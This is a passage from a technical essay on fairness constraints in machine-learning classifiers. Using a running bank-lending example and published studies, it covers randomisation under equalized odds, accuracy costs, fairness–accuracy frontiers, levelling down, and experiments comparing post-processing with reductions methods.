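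Agarwal and Deshpande prove that the best rule under demographic parity, equal opportunity or equal FPRs needs very little randomness, assuming that the rule may use the group and that the developer knows the true distribution. The rule ranks the people in each group by their probability of repaying and accepts those above a threshold. It needs random draws only for people whose probability is exactly at their group's threshold. With two groups, at least one best rule needs draws in only one group. If no single probability accounts for more than 1% of a group's repayers, a fixed threshold can come within half a percentage point of any target TPR, so the gain from randomising is small.

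Equalized odds can require many more random draws. At the bank, the mixture of two thresholds uses a draw for 500 of the 1,000 applicants in group 1. Without randomisation, a rule based on group and score band can satisfy equalized odds exactly only by accepting everyone or refusing everyone. The better of these two options makes 700 errors, compared with 460 for the randomised rule.

### Objections and replies

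One objection is that random decisions are arbitrary. A good borrower in band B of group 1 has an 80% chance of refusal under the equalized-odds rule, and nothing in the file explains why another applicant in the same band got a loan. Regulation B requires American lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, and here the true reason would be the random draw.

Random draws can also give the same person different answers on different occasions, a problem Agarwal and Deshpande mention, citing earlier work by Cotter and others. Someone with a 20% chance of a loan who applies five times, with a new draw each time, has a 67% chance of at least one acceptance. If everyone in bands B and C of group 1 did this, the group's TPR would rise from 0.6 to 0.84 and its FPR from 0.2 to 0.44. Group 2's rates would stay at 0.6 and 0.2, so the two groups' error rates would no longer be equal.

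Defenders of randomisation can reply that lotteries are a familiar way to choose between people with equal claims, as when a school has more applicants than places. A fixed threshold is also somewhat arbitrary, since a slightly different training sample might have put a borderline applicant on the other side. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) argues that arbitrary decisions are not wrong in themselves, but become a serious concern when the same algorithm shuts someone out of many opportunities. Independent draws at different lenders would make such repeated exclusion less likely.

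This reply works well for equal opportunity, where the best rule draws only among people with the same score, but it is much weaker for equalized odds. The bank gives bands B and C in group 1 the same 20% chance, although 82% of applicants in band B would repay and only 43% in band C. These are not close cases, and people in group 2 with the same scores face no lottery, so the objection is partly about disparate treatment as well as chance.

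The bank can prevent repeated draws by giving each person one fixed draw. It could calculate a number between 0 and 1 from a secret key and an identifier the applicant can't change, and accept anyone whose number is below their chance of a loan. Each lender should use its own key, or the same people would be unlucky at every lender. A fixed draw makes each person's result consistent, but two people with identical files can still get different answers.

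Calculating the number from the file instead would treat identical files alike, but applicants could get a new draw by changing a trivial detail, and the rates would no longer match if many people had identical files. In Agarwal and Deshpande's example, the bank would again have to accept everyone in the first group or no one. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta study this kind of conversion in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (2019), and their guarantee also weakens as more people share the same features.

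The bank could also avoid random draws by using just one of the classifiers that the reductions approach trained. In the worked run for equal opportunity, a random draw gave the 115 applicants in band C of group 2 a 92% chance of a loan. Using only the last classifier would remove that draw and hardly change the error rate. For equalized odds, no deterministic rule based on the bank's score bands comes close to the randomised rule unless the bank allows some gap between the groups.

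## What equal error rates cost in accuracy

A fairness constraint rules out some classifiers, so the best classifier that satisfies it can't make fewer errors than the best one overall. For the bank, exact equalized odds raises the error rate from 22.7% to 30.7%. Equal opportunity raises it to 25.0% if the bank has the score. These figures count errors against the recorded labels. If those labels are biased, a constraint can make the decisions more accurate when measured against the true labels.

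### Where the cost comes from

Under exact equalized odds, no group can do better than the common ROC curve, the pointwise minimum of the groups' own curves. A group for which the score is more accurate therefore loses the benefit of the extra accuracy.

Different base rates increase the loss of accuracy. Suppose the score worked only as well in group 1 as in group 2, so that both groups had group 2's ROC curve. With a separate threshold for each group, the bank would accept bands A to C in group 1, where more people repay, and only bands A and B in group 2, making 440 errors. Equalising the error rates would put both groups at the same point on the curve and raise the total to 460 errors, because the point with the fewest errors depends on the base rate.

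The bank's actual score is better in group 1 and makes 340 errors without a constraint. Under equalized odds it makes 460, as many as the worse score would, so the bank gains no accuracy from its extra information about group 1.

### The credit study

Hardt and colleagues measured the cost in lost profit, using 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003, which range from 300 to 850. They compared Asian, black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic borrowers. They counted a borrower as a defaulter if any of the borrower's accounts went unpaid for 90 days or more during the following 18 to 24 months.

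Lenders commonly require a score of 620 for prime-rate loans, which corresponds to an 18% default rate by this measure. The study therefore assumes a lender that breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of not defaulting. It then finds the most profitable thresholds under five rules:

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| Single threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
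| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

A single threshold for all groups costs almost no profit, but black borrowers who would not default remain at a disadvantage. Demographic parity gives them an advantage instead and costs 30.2% of the profit, while equal opportunity costs 7.2%.

Equalized odds reduces the lender's profit by 19.8%, because the lender can no longer use the score's better accuracy among white borrowers. The lender also becomes more cautious, so people in every group who would not default find it slightly harder to get a loan.

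The percentages depend on the outcome the study predicts. Hardt and colleagues chose default on any account because it is common enough to show the difference between their two criteria. Default on an individual new loan is much rarer, at about 2% for a score of 620.

They also depend on the cost of a default. Suppose the bank in the running example earns one unit on each loan that a borrower repays. The table gives its highest profit when a default loses one unit and when it loses two:

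| | Default loses 1 | Default loses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 460 (100%) | 340 (100%) |
| Equal opportunity | 425 (92%) | 253 (75%) |
| Equalized odds | 340 (74%) | 200 (59%) |

Both columns use the same applicants, score and criteria, but equalized odds costs 26% of the profit in the first and 41% in the second. The share of profit lost also does not measure accuracy. The 26% loss in the first column corresponds to an error rate 8 percentage points higher.

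### Allowing some gap

If exact equality would reduce accuracy too much, a developer can permit a gap between the groups' error rates. The *fairness–accuracy frontier* gives the best accuracy attainable at each permitted gap. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025), which derives a formula for such a frontier, distinguishes the lowest loss at exactly a given gap from the lowest loss at or below it. The second version is more common. It suits the bank, whose most accurate rule has a gap of 0.2, because forcing the gap to be exactly 0.3 would only add errors.

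Post-processing software normally aims for exact equality. To trace the rest of the frontier, Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that gives each group its own point instead of one common point. For the bank, it minimises

600 × (1 − TPR₁) + 400 × FPR₁ + 200 × (1 − TPR₂) + 300 × FPR₂

subject to

|TPR₁ − TPR₂| ≤ r

|FPR₁ − FPR₂| ≤ r

where r is the slack. Each group's point must also lie in the convex hull of its ROC curve. All these conditions are linear, because each absolute value stands for two inequalities and each edge of a hull adds one more. The slack here limits the gap between the groups directly, whereas the reductions approach limits each group's distance from the overall rate.

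With a slack of 0.1 and only the model's yes-or-no decisions, the bank could leave group 2 unchanged and lower group 1's TPR from 0.8 to 0.7, which would give 390 errors. Raising both TPRs together from there reduces the total, because each percentage point removes five errors in group 1 and adds four in group 2. The bank continues until the FPR gap also reaches 0.1, with an FPR of 0.186 and a TPR of 0.743 in group 1, and an FPR of 0.286 and a TPR of 0.643 in group 2. The result is about 386 errors, or 25.7%.

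To do this, the bank refuses one in fourteen of the group 1 applicants the model accepts, and accepts about one in nine of the group 2 applicants the model refuses. Exact equality required the bank to refuse about a quarter of the group 1 applicants the model accepted.

The same program gives the error rate at other levels of slack:

| Slack | From yes-or-no decisions | From the score |
|---|---|---|
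| 0 | 30.7% | 30.7% |
| 0.05 | 27.6% | 27.3% |
| 0.1 | 25.7% | 24.4% |
| 0.15 | 24.0% | 23.3% |
| 0.2 | 22.7% | 22.7% |

With some slack, the score reduces errors, because it lets the bank choose which applicants to reconsider.

Slack can also remove the need for random draws. Under exact equalized odds, the bank needs random draws to hold group 1 at (0.2, 0.6), below its own ROC curve. As the slack grows, group 1 moves up towards its curve, reaching it at (0.15, 0.65) when the slack is 0.05. At that slack or more, both groups are on the upper edges of their hulls.

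The bank still needs some random draws there, because its score has only four bands and the best points fall between thresholds. With a finely graded score, a fixed threshold for each group would come very close to those points. Cruz and Hardt give an example in which a slack of 0.05 makes randomisation unnecessary. In general, draws become unnecessary once every group's best point is on its own ROC curve, at a threshold the score provides. A bank that has only yes-or-no decisions has no other thresholds to choose from, so it needs draws until the slack reaches 0.2, when the constraint no longer has any effect.

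### The shape of the frontier

Removing the last part of the gap adds the most errors. If the bank uses its score, narrowing the gap from 0.2 to 0.11 adds about 16 errors, and narrowing it from 0.11 to zero adds another 104.

Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, proves a general result of this kind for equalized odds. If a developer may choose at random among classifiers, each further reduction of the same size in the violation lowers the best achievable accuracy by at least as much as the one before. This holds because the developer can mix any two classifiers, so the frontier of best achievable accuracy can't dip below the straight line between them. Mixing at most two deterministic classifiers can come as close as desired to any point on the frontier.

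Xu measures both accuracy and the violation of equalized odds as quantities of information. The violation is the information the prediction gives about the group once the label is known, and it is zero exactly when equalized odds holds. When classifiers are mixed by choosing between them at random, Xu assumes that an observer knows which one was chosen. Mixing a classifier that favours group 1 with one that favours group 2 therefore averages their violations, whereas in the methods of the earlier sections their opposite gaps in error rates can cancel.

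The theorem allows the loss in accuracy to be constant, so it doesn't guarantee that the loss rises steeply as the violation nears zero. Xu did find a steep rise on the UCI Bank data, where utility was nearly full at a very small violation but fell sharply when the violation was reduced further.

Xu also shows when a trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose that both labels occur in every group and that, among people with the same label, the features other than the group carry no information about the group. Then no classifier that satisfies equalized odds exactly can have higher utility than the best classifier that ignores the group. The lender who knew only each applicant's group and payment record is in this position, and could get below a 10% error rate only by making the groups' error rates unequal.

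When a developer relaxes a constraint, how quickly accuracy recovers depends on whose decisions change. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) analyses this mainly for demographic parity. If a person's probability of having Y = 1 is η, returning that person to the more accurate decision avoids |2η − 1| errors on average. The same arithmetic applies to the bank's threshold for equal opportunity. Band C in group 2 has 115 applicants, of whom 34.8% would repay, so refusing them again avoids 115 × 0.304, or 35 errors, and reduces the total from 375 to 340.

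Their theorem shows that accuracy and fairness trade off more efficiently when more people are close to the decision boundary of the fairest classifier. Sakata and Fukuchi use this to train a model whose internal features place more people near that boundary. A developer can then change the permitted gap by moving thresholds, without retraining.

*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) identifies which classifiers lie on the frontier for any single fairness measure, such as the gap in TPRs or in acceptance rates. If classifiers may use group membership, every classifier on the frontier applies one fixed threshold per group to the true probability that Y = 1. This holds whether the developer changes the data, the training or the output, so all three approaches face the same limit.

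Wilms and Heitz tested the idea on census income data with a training method that has no access to people's sex. At a gap of 0.05 in acceptance rates, the trained model in effect applied a lower threshold to one sex and a higher one to the other, although neither threshold was a sharp cutoff. They therefore ask whether the law should treat such a model differently from one with explicit group thresholds.

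Their theorem does not cover equalized odds, which restricts two rates at once. It can't simply carry over, because in the bank example no pair of fixed thresholds takes both groups to (0.2, 0.6). But the location of the frontier still depends on how the true probabilities are distributed in each group. An auditor could estimate those distributions without building a good predictor for every individual, and check how far an existing system falls short of the frontier.

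### Levelling down

The bank's exact equalized-odds rule closes the gap only by making group 1 worse off. It denies loans to 120 good borrowers in that group who would otherwise have received them, and it changes nothing for group 2.

Philosophers call this *levelling down*, and have long used it as an objection to theories that value equality for its own sake. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, raise this objection to methods that equalise rates between groups. They object to a better-served group's losses only when those losses benefit no one else.

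Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among black patients than among white ones. A hospital can reduce this gap by flagging more black patients whose risk is uncertain. This catches more cancers but also produces more false alarms, which at some point become unacceptable. The hospital can still close the rest of the gap by reclassifying some white patients from high risk to low risk. Those patients then go without follow-up care, and no black patient benefits.

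Software may equalise error rates partly by making them worse for the better-served group, because the constraint limits the gap between the groups' rates but doesn't set the level at which they meet. The method uses the level that produces the fewest errors. Changing the least certain decisions adds the fewest errors, and both groups have some of these. Improving the worse-served group's rates a little and worsening the other group's therefore often adds fewer errors than closing the whole gap by improving the worse-served group's rates.

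Equal opportunity can have the same effect. If each default loses the bank two units, its most profitable TPRs without a constraint are 0.8 in group 1 and 0.4 in group 2. Under equal opportunity, the bank sets both to 0.6 and makes a profit of 253. It could instead keep group 1 at 0.8 and raise group 2 to match, but its profit would fall to 210.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also ran the exponentiated gradient code from Fairlearn's quick-start guide on the Adult census data, modified to allow deeper decision trees. They equalised acceptance rates, true positive rates and true negative rates in turn. Each time, the rate rose in one group and fell in the other. They acknowledge that this does not settle whether the losses were avoidable. Standard reports make that question harder to answer because they give only the gap between groups, which looks the same whether one group gained or the other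 lost. A developer can see which happened by comparing each group's rates before and after the correction.

A simulation by Wilms and Heitz gives a more extreme case. They consider a decision that benefits people with Y = 1 and harms people with Y = 0, such as a treatment with severe side effects, and try to equalise the average benefit in two groups. To narrow the gap, the decision-maker's best option is at first to treat everyone in the better-off group, including people the treatment will probably harm. To narrow it further, the best option is to withhold treatment from the members of that group most likely to benefit.

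Such solutions can still be on a fairness–accuracy frontier, because some definitions of the frontier count a smaller gap as an advantage in itself. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a policymaker who values fairness may then choose an algorithm that is dominated in accuracy. The bank's exact equalized-odds rule is an example.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down is sometimes justified. Levelling down may be necessary to remove an entrenched advantage when resources are limited, for example when a college can't fund women's sport at the level of its most favoured men's teams. It can also serve as a temporary protest, as when Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing all marriage licences until the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry. Neither reason applies to cancer screening, where detecting one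 patient's illness takes nothing from another. Lending is less clear, because a lender with limited funds could lend group 2 the money it withholds from group 1, though the bank's equalized-odds rule does not do this.

### Better models, minimum rates and better data

Hardt and colleagues reply that the loss falls on the lender rather than on the worse-served group. Unlike the group, the lender can invest in better predictions, so the loss gives it an incentive to improve its predictions for that group.

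The bank's figures show how strong this incentive can be. Suppose the bank could make its score as accurate in group 2 as in group 1. This would cut errors from 340 to 300 without a constraint, from 375 to 300 under equal opportunity, and from 460 to 300 under equalized odds. The improvement would remove four times as many errors under equalized odds as without a constraint, and afterwards the constraint would add no errors.

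However, until the score improves, the bank is not the only one to lose out. The 120 good borrowers who no longer get loans do too, and they can't improve the score. The incentive also works only if the bank can improve it. Hardt and colleagues themselves recommend post-processing only when investing in better features and more data is no longer an option, and the incentive can then achieve little. Their argument therefore gives a regulator a stronger reason to require equal error rates than it gives a developer to accept the exact solution permanently.

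Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with *minimum rate constraints*, which set a floor for every group. If the bank required a TPR of at least 0.7 in every group, it would leave group 1 at 0.8 and accept a random half of band C in group 2. It would make about 358 errors (23.8%), and no good borrower would lose a loan. The reductions approach could enforce such a floor, because a minimum TPR is also a linear constraint on an average over a fixed set of people.

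A floor on one rate can still make another rate worse. In this example, the FPR in group 2 rises from 0.2 to 0.325, so more people in that group take on loans they can't repay. The bank could add a ceiling of 0.2 on the FPR, but no rule based on its current score could then give group 2 a TPR above 0.6. The bank can always satisfy an equality constraint by serving group 1 worse, but it can't meet both the floor and the ceiling until it predicts better for group 2. Someone also has to choose the minimum rates, which requires judging how much harm each kind of error does.

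Better data reduces the conflict, but a developer with a limited budget has to decide where to collect it. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study this for two groups that must share one linear model. They measure unfairness as the difference between the groups' average squared errors, not the gap in TPRs or FPRs. They show that estimating the model from a finite sample can raise one group's error while lowering the other's, even when the overall loss hardly changes. The developer may therefore get a different balance between the groups than intended.

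The best way to divide the sample depends on what the developer knows. If the developer knows the distribution of features in each group, Fallah and colleagues recommend collecting more outcomes from groups that have more weight in the objective, noisier outcomes or more variable relevant features. If the developer doesn't know the distributions and the features predict the outcome very differently in the two groups, the sample should be closer to an even split. A bank with files on all its applicants but repayment records for only some of them is nearer the first case, so it should not default to an even split.

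## How the methods compare in experiments

In theory, either method can perform better. Post-processing loses no accuracy if the score is Bayes-optimal, but it may do no better than a coin toss if the model is too simple. The reductions approach can avoid that failure, but it relies on a learning algorithm that handles weighted examples well. The first experiments favoured the reductions approach, but later ones with better-matched comparisons have mostly favoured post-processing.

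### The first comparison

Agarwal and colleagues compared exponentiated gradient with post-processing on four data sets:

| Data set | Examples | Outcome to predict | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Men and women |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | Reoffending | Black and white defendants |
| Law school | 20,649 | Passing the bar exam | Black and white students |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | Having a prestigious occupation | Men and women |

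Agarwal et al. also tested the methods on the Adult dataset with four groups, combining sex with a white or non-white category. In each case they trained on a random 75% of the examples and tested on the rest, using logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees as base learners. Post-processing requires each person's group at decision time, so they gave every method the protected attribute as a feature to keep the comparison even.

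Agarwal et al. (2018) ran exponentiated gradient with many values of the slack to produce a frontier of classifiers, but ran post-processing only at exact equality, with thresholds fitted on the training examples, which produced a single point. Exponentiated gradient generally matched or beat post-processing. Post-processing left gaps on the test data that were statistically indistinguishable from zero, but its error rate was sometimes higher than that of a reductions classifier whose gap was also indistinguishable from zero.

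This last result is weaker than it sounds, because a small gap is hard to distinguish from no gap on a small test set. The COMPAS test set contained about 1,980 people. If they were spread evenly over the four cells, the standard error of a gap between two rates near one half would be 0.032, so a true gap of 0.05 could easily go undetected. A reductions classifier that allowed a small gap could therefore make fewer errors than an exactly equalised one, even if the reductions method were no better.

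On most data sets, nearly all the methods substantially reduced the gaps with little loss of accuracy. The exception was the Dutch census, where errors rose the most in relative terms.

### Results that change with the split

Agarwal and colleagues split each data set into training and test sets at random, and a different split might have changed the ranking of the methods. In 2019 Friedler and co-authors compared a range of fairness methods on several benchmark data sets and, according to Narla, found that the results were sensitive to this split.

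Part of this instability may come from careless training. Schelter, He and colleagues (2019), in *FairPrep*, traced much of the variability in earlier studies to a lack of hyperparameter tuning. Tuning means trying out different settings, such as the depth of a decision tree, before choosing a model. Different ways of cleaning the data also changed how well the methods worked.

Group error rates vary with the sample even when overall accuracy is stable. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) trained many models on different samples of the same data. In one run, false positives made up 20% of the decisions about non-white people and 10% of those about white people. In other runs with a similar overall error, white people had more false positives. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) split COMPAS and Adult at random 20 times and looked at small subgroups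 defined by several attributes. For one such subgroup in COMPAS, the gap in acceptance rates would have exceeded a fixed limit in about half the splits.

A method can therefore come out ahead on one split by chance. For a broader comparison, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, tested 17 methods, including equalized-odds post-processing, on eight decision tasks, with 11 measures of performance and four of fairness. The best method outperformed the others in only 30% of the scenarios. This doesn't settle which method is best for equalized odds, because some of the methods are designed to equalise acceptance rates, which usually conflicts with equalising error rates.

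### Problems with the benchmark data

Three small data sets, Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, have dominated this research, and all three have serious faults.

The Adult dataset comes from a 1994 census survey. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) uses a version in which 24% of people earn more than $50,000 (about 30% of the men and 11% of the women). A classifier that predicts a low income for everyone is therefore 76% accurate, which leaves little room for methods to differ in accuracy.

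COMPAS has the data-processing error described earlier. Cruz and Hardt left it out of their experiments because its outcomes also suffer from measurement bias and some of its features leak information about the label. German Credit has only 1,000 records, which date from 1973 to 1975. A test set of a quarter of them would contain about 75 bad borrowers, too few to compare error rates across groups. Coding errors also make it impossible to recover the applicants' sex, although researchers often use it as the protected attribute.

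*Retiring Adult* (Ding et al., 2021) proposed a replacement for the Adult data set. The accompanying software package, folktables, builds prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. The folktables income task has 1.6 million records for 2018 alone. FairGround, a collection from 2025, provides many other data sets in a common format.

Oldfield and colleagues still used all three of the old data sets in their 2025 benchmark of methods that change the training data. One method, learned fair representations, relabelled every German Credit applicant as a good borrower and left only 161 of the 2,795 positive labels in COMPAS. The altered German Credit data scored perfectly on the benchmark's measures of group fairness but no longer contained any information about credit risk.

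### Two flaws in earlier comparisons

By 2023, hundreds of papers had reported improvements over post-processing. Cruz and Hardt argue that two flaws in the comparisons could explain many of these improvements.

The first is that the methods are compared at different levels of slack. Methods that act on the data or the training usually leave some gap between groups, while researchers usually ran post-processing at exact equality because the standard software offered no other option. Suppose a new method gives the bank an error rate of 28% with a gap of 0.05. Post-processing the bank's score with a slack of 0.05 gives 27.3%, so the new method is slightly worse. It would seem better if compared with post-processing at exact equality, which has an error rate of 30.7%.

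The second flaw is unequal base models. A new method may use a better learning algorithm or train for longer, and so produce a better score. Its advantage then doesn't come from how it equalises error rates, and post-processing the better score might work just as well.

Both flaws may have affected the 2018 comparison. Its design gave the two methods different amounts of slack. The base models also differed. Although both methods used the same learners, post-processing started from one trained model, while exponentiated gradient combined several. A mixture of logistic regressions trained with different weights can sometimes fit patterns that a single one can't.

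### Unprocessing

The relaxed linear program from the previous section handles unequal slack. For unequal base models, Cruz and Hardt introduced *unprocessing*, which removes the fairness constraint from a trained model. A researcher keeps the model's score and chooses the threshold for each group that gives the fewest errors, with no limit on the gap. The result shows how accurate the model could have been without the constraint.

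Suppose the bank compares its post-processed model, which makes 460 errors, with a rival that also equalises error rates but makes 320. The rival's score works as well in group 2 as in group 1.

| | Errors with equal error rates | Errors after unprocessing | Errors after post-processing the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's model | 460 | 340 | 460 |
| Rival | 320 | 300 | 300 |

Unprocessing shows that the rival has the better score, since without a constraint the rival's model makes 300 errors and the bank's makes 340. Post-processing the rival's score then equalises the error rates with 300 errors, 20 fewer than the rival's own method. The rival therefore won because of its score, even though its method of equalising the rates was slightly worse than post-processing.

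Unprocessing changes very little for models trained without fairness constraints. Their scores tend to be calibrated within groups, so the best threshold is already nearly the same for every group.

### The experiment with 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt used five census tasks from folktables. They ran each task once with the four largest racial groups and once with only black and white residents. They also used the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), in which the task is to predict whether someone uses medical services heavily. This gave them 11 settings on six data sets.

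In each setting they trained 1,000 models, 50 of each of 20 kinds. Four kinds were ordinary gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The other 16 each combined one of these learners with one of five fairness methods. Two methods change the data: learned fair representations and the correlation remover, which removes the features' correlation with the protected attribute. The other three change the training: exponentiated gradient, grid search and FairGBM, a version of gradient boosting with built-in constraints. The hyperparameters were chosen at random for each model, so that no method would do worse just because it was poorly tuned.

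For the census tasks, they used 60% of the records for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They then proceeded as follows:

1. Train all 1,000 models on the training data.
2. Unprocess every model on the validation data.
3. Pick the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, whatever method produced it and however large its gap.
4. Post-process that model's score on the validation data, once for each permitted gap from zero up to the model's own gap, in steps of 0.01.
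5. Measure the accuracy and the gap of all 1,000 original models and all the post-processed versions on the test data.

The gap was the largest difference between any two groups in either the TPR or the FPR.

In every setting, post-processing this one model matched or beat all the others at every level of the gap, within 95% confidence intervals. If anything, the comparison favoured the other models. Cruz and Hardt chose the model to post-process before looking at the test data, but compared it with the best test results among 1,000 other models, some of which will have done well by luck.

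Of the other methods, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM came closest, and neither was consistently better. Learned fair representations could bring the gap close to zero, but with a large loss of accuracy.

Exponentiated gradient also took about ten times as long to train as the gradient boosting model it started from, and longer on some tasks. Post-processing added little training time, most of it spent calculating scores for the validation data. Solving the linear program usually took a few seconds.

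### Where the most accurate models came from

Gradient boosting produced the most accurate model on all five census tasks. But on three of them, that model had come from a fairness method:

| Census task (four racial groups) | Records | Method behind the most accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.6 million | None |
| Public health coverage | 1.1 million | None |
| Travel time to work | 1.4 million | Correlation remover |
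| Change of address | 0.6 million | Grid search |
| Employment | 2.3 million | Correlation remover |

(For employment, one caption in the paper's appendix names grid search instead.)

The experiment supports finding the most accurate score by any means, including fairness methods, and then post-processing it. It doesn't quite show that a developer can ignore fairness methods during training, because on three tasks a developer who tried only ordinary training would have missed the best score.

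The loss from missing it may be small, however. Six of the 20 kinds of model used gradient boosting, and only one of the six was ordinary gradient boosting. If all six produced equally good scores, the ordinary kind would come first on about one task in six, so coming first on two of five is no sign that it is worse. On the income task, models trained with exponentiated gradient or FairGBM had accuracy and gaps in the same range as ordinary models after Cruz and Hardt unprocessed them.

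When a fairness method scores better, the reason may have little to do with fairness. Cruz and Hardt suggest that exponentiated gradient's extra computation could give it an advantage. They also cite research in which fairness constraints improved learning from mislabelled data, and other work linking such constraints to robustness to changes in the population.

The rule also affects how the methods compare in computing time. Post-processing takes little time once the best score is available, but finding that score among 1,000 candidates takes much more. The whole study took 20,526 hours of processor time. A developer with limited computing resources would do better to tune ordinary gradient boosting and post-process the result than to repeat this search.

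### Limits of the result

Some of the 11 settings provide stronger evidence than others. With only black and white residents, the most accurate model had a gap below 0.1 on four of the five census tasks, and below 0.01 for change of address and employment. Those two tasks had almost nothing to equalise, so any reasonable method would have done well. On the income task, the gap was 0.16 with two groups and 0.38 with four, which makes the four-group version a much harder test.

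MEPS has about 49,000 records, far fewer than any of the census tasks, and its confidence intervals were the widest, so the methods could appear to match there even if they differ. Cruz and Hardt add that scores learned from smaller data sets may be further from Bayes-optimal, in which case the guarantee for post-processing no longer holds.

All six data sets are tables of survey answers, where gradient boosting does very well. A lender that must use a simple scorecard can't choose the most accurate of 20 kinds of model. No model based on logistic regression came near the frontier on the income and health coverage tasks, and the main comparison doesn't show whether a post-processed logistic regression would match a constrained one. In theory, constrained training is most likely to do better than post-processing with simple models like these.

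A lender that doesn't know applicants' groups, or isn't allowed to use them, can't use the method that did best in all 11 settings. For that lender, only the ranking of the remaining methods matters.

### A newer method that seems to do better

Some later papers still report large improvements over post-processing. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) adds a penalty for dependence on the protected attribute to the training loss. On Adult, with men and women as the groups, it compares this method with equalized-odds post-processing:

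| | Accuracy | AUC | Gap in acceptance rates | Error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with the penalty | 83.3% | 90.2% | 2.4 points | 2.3 points |
| Post-processing | 80.3% | 84.4% | 5.8 points | 2.1 points |

The slack is nearly the same in both rows, so it can't explain the difference of three percentage points in accuracy. Another possible explanation comes from the AUC (the area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that a random person with Y = 1 gets a higher score than a random person with Y = 0. Post-processing doesn't change the score itself, so a much lower AUC means either that the post-processed model started with a worse score or that the paper calculated the AUC after random draws had added noise to it. In the first case, the comparison is flawed because the base models are unequal.

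The two methods may also have faced different constraints. The post-processor had to equalise both the TPRs and the FPRs, while the penalty method may only have had to bring the TPRs together. Base rates on Adult differ by 0.195 between men and women, so by the formula given earlier, equal error rates would make the gap in acceptance rates 0.195 × (TPR − FPR). A small gap in acceptance rates therefore requires a small TPR − FPR. If the error-rate gap in the table is the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap, the penalty method's figures imply that TPR − FPR is at most 0.24, which limits accuracy on Adult to about 82%. The reported accuracy is 83.3%, so the table must use a looser measure, perhaps the TPR gap alone.

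A fair test would be to unprocess the new model and then post-process its score to the same gap under the same criterion. Until someone does that, the result isn't evidence against Cruz and Hardt.

### Training on private synthetic data

Organisations that can't share personal records sometimes release *synthetic data*, artificial records with similar statistical patterns. *Differential privacy* adds noise to the process so that no single person's record affects the result much. The noise distorts the patterns that a classifier learns from, and the effect tends to be worst for small groups.

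Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene*, tested the AIF360 implementations of eight fairness methods under these conditions. They generated synthetic versions of Adult, COMPAS, Utah census data and an artificial data set with known biases, at 12 levels of privacy. They trained logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost (a gradient boosting package) on the synthetic records, tested them on real ones, and repeated everything with 20 random seeds.

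The most reliable methods included equalized-odds post-processing and reject option classification, which changes decisions for people close to the threshold. Exponentiated gradient kept accuracy close to that of ordinary training but reduced the gaps less, and grid search made little difference.

To compare the types of method, the authors gave each classifier a score that combines its performance U (accuracy or the F1 score) with its gap m (in TPRs or in acceptance rates):

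√[0.5 × (1 − U)² + 0.5 × m²]

The better of the two post-processing methods beat the better of the two reductions in 79.2% of 11,088 comparisons, and beat the best method that changes the data in 72.8%.

These percentages combine the method of Hardt and colleagues with reject option classification, which may account for many of the wins. They also depend on how the formula weighs accuracy against the gap. A classifier with 80% accuracy and a gap of 0.02 scores 0.142, narrowly better than the 0.147 of one with 83% accuracy and a gap of 0.12. A lender that put a little more weight on accuracy would prefer the second, which is the kind of classifier that exponentiated gradient tended to produce. The benchmark also never measured the FPR gap, so it tested equalized-odds post-processing on only one of the two gaps it is designed to close.

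The design gave post-processing an advantage that it would often have in practice too, because it was fitted on held-out real records while the reductions had only synthetic ones. The reductions calculate their costs from the number of people in each cell, so if noise distorts those counts, the reductions equalise the wrong rates. The conclusion still held when post-processing was also fitted on private data. Tuning the two reductions improved some of their results, but post-processing stayed ahead.

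The benchmark's main result agrees with Cruz and Hardt's, although the benchmark used smaller data sets, noisy training data, and exact equality instead of a range of gaps. The effect of fairness corrections also depended on the measure. On average across all the methods, they reduced the TPR gap between groups by 0.12 and the gap in acceptance rates by 0.09, but increased the gap in overall accuracy by 0.02.

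### Eight evaluations of Fairlearn's post-processing

Narla's study of September 2026 tests whether post-processing reduces gaps at all outside the usual benchmarks. It applies Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer to eight evaluations in areas such as criminal justice, lending, health care and education. Two of the eight use the same law-school data, so there are seven independent sources. Each evaluation uses two or three learners, for a total of 21 cases, and Narla ran each case once for demographic parity and once for equalized odds.

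The headline finding is about demographic parity. Post-processing narrowed the gap in acceptance rates in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 0.2, and widened it in 3 of the 4 where it had been below 0.05. Counting the equalized-odds results in the same way gives a similar pattern:

| Gap before post-processing | Demographic parity: gap narrowed | Equalized odds: gap narrowed |
|---|---|---|
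| Above 0.2 | 9 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| Below 0.05 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 3 |

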